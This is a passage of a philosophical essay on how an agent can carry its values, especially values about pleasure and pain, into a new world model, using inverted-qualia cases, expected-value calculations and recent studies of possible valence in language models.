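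The results about rewards support the claim that we can't tell from an agent's choices which states feel good to it without an assumption about how feelings lead to choices. They don't show that Inverted Ian is possible. The maximiser that likes left and the minimiser that dislikes it may be two descriptions of one machine, and calling a reward a cost doesn't give that machine a second way to feel. Sometimes the two descriptions fit different agents, as with the two versions of Alice, but those agents work differently inside. Ian and his ordinary counterpart work in the same way, so a functionalist can accept every theorem about rewards and still deny that Inverted Ian could exist.

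Looking inside an agent can therefore reveal evidence that its choices don't provide, but the numbers stored there still need interpreting. An engineer might open up the robot in the garden room and find a reward of −1 for every step it stays there. That wouldn't show that the robot was suffering, because programmers sometimes add potentials just to help a system learn faster.

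## What follows for carrying values into a new world model?

When an agent replaces its world model, the rest of the world doesn't change, and anyone who was in pain still is. But the agent has to decide which states of the new model represent pain. It can't work that out from a creature's choices or the numbers inside the creature without further assumptions.

People who learn physics face the same problem and mostly avoid it. Their everyday model contains persons who feel some amount of pleasure or pain, and their values refer to those amounts. Physics describes particles with positions and velocities, and no particle is labelled "pain". People keep the everyday model and use physics only for special purposes, so they never have to decide which patterns of moving particles constitute pain. An agent that thought only in terms of particles would have to decide. De Blanc's method would pick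 out the patterns that behave as pain does in the everyday model, such as those that follow injuries and precede cries and limping. Whether the agent should care about those patterns depends on what it valued and on how feelings are related to function.

### Four cases

| What the agent values | How feelings are related to function | Does structural translation preserve the value? |
|---|---|---|
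| What creatures do or get | Makes no difference | Yes, if no symmetry interferes |
| How creatures feel | Feelings are functional states | Yes, if no symmetry interferes and the models are detailed enough |
| How creatures feel | A law of nature connects them | Yes, on the same conditions, wherever the law holds |
| How creatures feel | Feelings can differ while function stays the same | No |

Inverted Ian poses no problem for an agent that only wants people to get what they choose. If he chooses his dinner and gets it, the agent has succeeded, whether the meal feels like delight or agony. Inversion also doesn't affect the goal of the robot that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. Such values can still go wrong for other reasons. A symmetry may leave two matchings equally good, and an agent that wants red fire hydrants may accept green ones if its inputs are the same either way,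 as on Inverted Earth.

If functionalism is true, pain is a functional state, and a translation that finds the state has found the pain. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains why an agent should then go on caring about it. If X turns out to consist of Y, Arbital recommends that people by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles doesn't feel warm, so they might conclude that nothing in the universe is really warm. On Arbital's view, they should by default value the moving particles as they valued heat, because the moving particles are the heat and not a substitute for it. Functionalists can say the same about pain and the activity that constitutes it.

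Arbital concedes that consistency doesn't require this, since someone who lost all interest in warmth would also be consistent and would have no wish to change back. The argument is for people who haven't yet made up their minds, and its point is that they had no right to expect the lowest level of the universe to match their mental pictures.

Even a functionalist can't always carry a value over using only the old model. If that model describes pain only as something that follows an injury and precedes a yelp, a toy that yelps when someone drops it fits the description as well as a dog does. A functionalist who thinks only the dog is in pain has to add details about the dog's brain.

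The old model may also have treated two things as one. Arbital gives a hypothetical example in which people value the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire. If they learned that the two are physically different, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. Pain may be a real example, since people with pain asymbolia have the sensation without the unpleasantness. Most of us would probably say that the unpleasantness is the bad part, but we would say so because we know what it is like. A model that represents pain as a single state contains nothing to support that answer.

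Sometimes the old model is wrong. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and Arbital gives the example of people who came to value that fluid. After learning that it doesn't exist, they could value the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, or they could return to the liking for warmth that led them to value caloric. Arbital suggests that the second option is usually more appealing when the theory rested on a factual mistake. De Blanc's method doesn't allow it, because the method takes the old model as given and finds whatever resembles it most.

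### When a law connects function and feeling

Chalmers distinguishes the strength of the laws that connect matter with experience from their shape. Their strength is whether they hold necessarily or, like the law of gravity, just happen to hold. Their shape is which physical properties experience depends on. His principle that functional duplicates have the same experiences is about shape. He calls this view "nonreductive functionalism" because it says that function determines experience, but not that experience is nothing more than function.

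An agent choosing between possible futures of this world needs to know only the structure of the world's laws, because it will never have to act where those laws fail. Similarly, an engineer never has to build a bridge in a world without gravity.

To apply Chalmers's principle, the agent needs an example of a system that has a given experience, and Chalmers treats the claim that a system has it as an empirical premise. The principle also covers only functional duplicates of that system, so the agent can't use it to work out what a dog feels, or what a person feels after engineers have doubled their memory.

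Arbital's advice about heat also needs adjusting if pain and the functional state that accompanies it are separate things connected by a law. Arbital describes people who find the link between heat and motion too complicated to picture. They might feel that they were being asked to believe in mysterious "bridging laws" that add warmth wherever particles move quickly. Arbital says they should value the motion anyway, which makes sense because heat would still be motion. But if a bridging law really did add the warmth, an agent that valued warmth should value the motion only as a sign of it. This would make no difference to what the agent did as long as the law held.

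If there is no such law, and two functional duplicates in this world can feel different things, a structural translation assigns both the same value and is wrong about at least one. Arbital remarks that people want their friends to actually be happy, and wouldn't settle for deceiving themselves into believing it. A friend who did everything a happy person does but felt wretched would not fulfil that wish.

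The friend might not even know that they are miserable. The philosopher John Searle imagined surgeons replacing a patient's brain with silicon bit by bit. The patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form a new belief or wish, because every part of his brain still does what it did before. By the same reasoning, the wretched friend would sincerely believe that life was going well. People who value knowing their own minds may find this worse than misery the friend could recognize, while others will doubt that anyone could be in agony and take it for happiness.

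### Hue and sign

How much an inversion matters depends on what the agent values. Suppose that a state is worth u if it feels as expected and v if it feels the opposite way, and that the chance of inversion is p. The state's expected worth is

(1 − p)u + pv.

A colour swap matters only to an agent that prefers one hue to another. If the agent values experiences of red and green equally, u and v are the same and p drops out. An agent that wants people to see many different colours is also unaffected, because a swap preserves the variety. Someone with a mild preference might value seeing red at 3 and seeing green at 1. An experience that person takes to be of red then has an expected value of 3 − 2p, which never falls below 1.

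A valence swap reverses the sign. If a state is worth 10 when it is pleasant and −10 when it is painful, its expected worth is

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10(1 − 2p).

| Chance of inversion | Worth of an experience of red | Worth of a pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −8 |

If p is the same for all creatures and all their states, the agent multiplies the value of every pleasure and pain by 1 − 2p. While p is below 0.5, it still ranks pleasures in the same order but gives up less for them. With p at 0.1, for example, a person's pleasure that was worth 10 counts as 8, so the agent would no longer sacrifice something worth 9 to provide it. At 0.5, pleasure and pain stop influencing its choices, and above 0.5 it starts preferring what it used to avoid.

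The break-even point is lower if suffering counts for more than pleasure. If the painful version of the state is worth −30, the expected worth is 10 − 40p, which reaches zero at p = 0.25.

Gambles with the same average outcome can also carry very different risks. Suppose an agent could create a million silicon duplicates of contented people, with a 10 per cent chance of inversion. If each duplicate's feelings depended on a separate accident, about 900,000 would be happy and 100,000 would suffer. If their feelings depended on a law about silicon, there would be a 90 per cent chance that all were happy and a 10 per cent chance that all were in misery. The expected total is 8 million in both cases, but a cautious agent might accept the first gamble and refuse the second. The law seems more likely than a million accidents, so creating more duplicates would not spread the risk.

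*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) argues that exchanging one person's red for another's green would have no causal consequences, while exchanging pleasure for pain would lead people to make fatal choices. The claim about pleasure and pain is true only if feelings keep their usual effects after the exchange, and Ian's do not. An agent that watched someone begin to enjoy burns could correct its translation, but a swap like Ian's could mislead it indefinitely.

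### What could repair the translation?

| Remedy | Effect on non-uniqueness | Effect on omission |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the feeling by a sample | Removes it if the agent can locate the sample in both models | Makes clear what the agent valued, but not where else to find it |
| Preserving physical makeup | Removes it if the rival states differ physically | Removes it if physical makeup determines feeling |
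| Adding inputs and outputs | Removes it if they break the symmetry | None |
| Spreading credence over rival translations | Prevents an arbitrary choice | Limits the damage |

People can name a feeling by pointing to one of their own. Someone enjoying a swim can say, "I want there to be more of this." An agent that took this as its goal could not assume that a state with the same function would, by definition, satisfy it. The philosopher David Papineau says that concepts of this kind "quote" an experience. He holds that they have no built-in connection to any description of the brain, so we always learn something new when we find out that the experience consists of a certain physical property or plays a certain causal role.

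A sample therefore shows what the agent cares about without showing which other states have the same quality. Papineau notes that dualists and most materialists both accept concepts of this kind. Dualists think these concepts refer to something non-material, while materialists think they refer to material properties we could also describe in other terms. A silicon duplicate has the same feeling if the swimmer's word "this" refers to a causal role, but not if it refers to a property of living neurons.

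Papineau has also argued that phenomenal concepts are vague. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether the duplicate has "this", and an agent would have to decide how much to value the duplicate's state instead of finding out. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that his argument fails. If so, there is one less reason to think that the question has no answer, though the concepts could still be vague.

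A sample handles symmetry better. In the three-state example, nothing in the structure distinguished a from b. But suppose the builders started the agent in state a, and the new model puts it in x at that moment. Then x must correspond to a. The sample still works after the old model is gone because the event is part of the world, whereas marks recording it on the old model would be lost. De Blanc suggests that programmers might give utilities for only some states of a model and leave the agent to extend them to the rest. A sample could be one of those states, although the agent would still need a rule for deciding which other states resemble it.

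The most cautious remedy is to preserve physical makeup as well as organisation. This applies more to what the agent does after the translation than to the translation itself, since adopting a new model doesn't change anyone's neurons. An agent hardly depends on any theory about experience in silicon if it leaves people's brains alone and only helps them into states they already know to be pleasant. The risk begins when the agent builds new creatures or rebuilds existing ones.

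Chalmers's principle implies that a population of people or a system of water pipes, if organised like a brain, would have a brain's experiences. People who find that incredible have a reason to insist that consciousness requires neurons. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. Mogensen points out that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires. In that world, preserving the organisation would mean keeping cells of that kind.

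The remedy has drawbacks. An agent that required human tissue would have no way to assess the pain of Lewis's Martian, and would have to decide how much the tissue could change before it stopped counting. The remedy also fails if feelings can vary while all the physical facts stay the same, as in Ross's story of the patient whose brain returns to its original state but who still sees strawberries as green.

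Adding inputs and outputs worked in the corridor because the shared symbols for left and right ruled out a reversed matching. De Blanc leaves open what should happen when engineers replace the agent's sensors or motors. If the robot gets a new camera and new wheels, and nobody tells it which of their signals correspond to the old ones, a matching that swaps left and right throughout fits perfectly. A robot that wanted to be at the right end of the corridor might then go to the left end. Further inputs and outputs could remove this ambiguity, but no number of them would reveal Ian's inversion, because he shares them all with his ordinary counterpart.

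Spreading credence means keeping several translations and giving each a probability. De Blanc expects that in practice an agent will have a probability distribution over many models, and that the programmer's utility function will be translated to all of them before anyone switches the agent on. Rival translations into a single model could also be given probabilities. If x and y each have an even chance of being the valuable state, choosing either has an expected value of 1/2.

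Keeping both translations differs from evenly blending the two matchings, although both make x and y worth 1/2 each. The blend fixes those values permanently, whereas an agent that keeps both translations has a reason to ask its programmers which state they meant, because the answer would raise the expected worth of its choice from 1/2 to 1.

An agent can guard against overlooking valence inversion by giving the possibility some credence. Suppose it gives 80 per cent credence to theories that rule out inversion in silicon duplicates, and considers inversion as likely as not on the remaining theories. Then p, the probability of inversion, is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If inversion would turn a pleasure worth 10 into a pain worth −10, the expected value is 8. The agent can calculate this only if its programmers included the possibility that feelings vary independently of function. If its models contain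 only functional states, it has no inversion hypothesis to assign a probability to.

### What words and rewards reveal about AI systems

Researchers have begun to look for signs of pleasure and pain in language models, which share neither our physical makeup nor, as far as anyone knows, our functional organisation. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that what models say they prefer correlates with what they do in a virtual environment. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) finds a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones in the models' behaviour, and reports that models try to end the bad ones when they can. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, objects that preferences, beliefs or role-play could explain such results. For example, judging a topic inappropriate might lead a model both to end the conversation and to report that it made the model sad. In a study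 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same internal directions represented the emotions of the model's own character, the user and people in stories, so they may be closer to beliefs about emotions than to emotions. Williams considers it "wide open" whether these models have even the functional role of valence.

Rewards are no easier to interpret. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that a training reward often adjusts a network only after the network has processed an input, so the reward can't be part of how it evaluates that input. A better candidate for such an evaluation is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that rates possible future positions during play. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that, after models learned to navigate a maze of emotionally neutral symbols, pushing a model's internal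 activity towards the pattern for punished moves made it describe itself more negatively. Williams suggests that the pattern may track how well a task is going, which a calm chess player can do without feeling much. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal signals for descriptions of pain and pleasure changed its choices, but warns that this doesn't establish that the model feels anything. David Reinstein (2026), in *The "talker–feeler gap"*, doubts that better tools would help, because the part of a system that produces words may have no information about how any part that feels is faring. Reinstein concludes that people who want to maximise expected pleasure should ignore the question of AI feelings.

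### Can a value guide action if no structural fact tracks it?

Reinstein's conclusion resembles a general objection to worrying about what a translation leaves out. To act on a value, an agent must expect some actions to serve it better than others. No observation distinguishes a world in which Ian enjoys his dinner from one in which he suffers through it, so the agent cannot plan to bring about one rather than the other. A translation that ignores the difference therefore loses nothing the agent could have used.

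The objection is right about an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to inversion in every creature, since every creature's pleasures and pains then have an expected value of zero. If that probability is 0.1 for every creature, the agent has a reason to serve Ian his dinner, but a structural translation would lead it to do the same.

The two kinds of agent can choose differently when p differs between options. Suppose a man can keep his present brain, which gives him days worth 9, or exchange it for a silicon version that works slightly better and would give him days worth 10 if he felt as he seemed to. The chance of inversion is negligible in his own brain and 0.1 in the silicon one. A purely structural translation favours silicon, because 10 is more than 9. An agent that cares how he feels favours the brain, because the risk of inversion lowers the expected value of a silicon day to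 8. It can make that choice without being able to detect an inversion, as long as it has some reason to think one option riskier.

A defender of the objection can reply that the difference between neurons and silicon is structural in a detailed enough model. That is fair, and it narrows the objection to qualities that vary independently of every physical fact. An agent would have no reason to think an inversion of those qualities more likely under one plan than another, so the possibility couldn't help it choose between plans that affect the same pleasures and pains.

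With colours, someone might say that a difference nobody can register isn't a difference at all. This is harder to say about agony, because the person who feels it seems to register it, even if everything they say and believe is cheerful. A value can also be meaningful even if it doesn't guide action. Nobody can now help an animal that burned to death a million years ago, but its pain was still bad.
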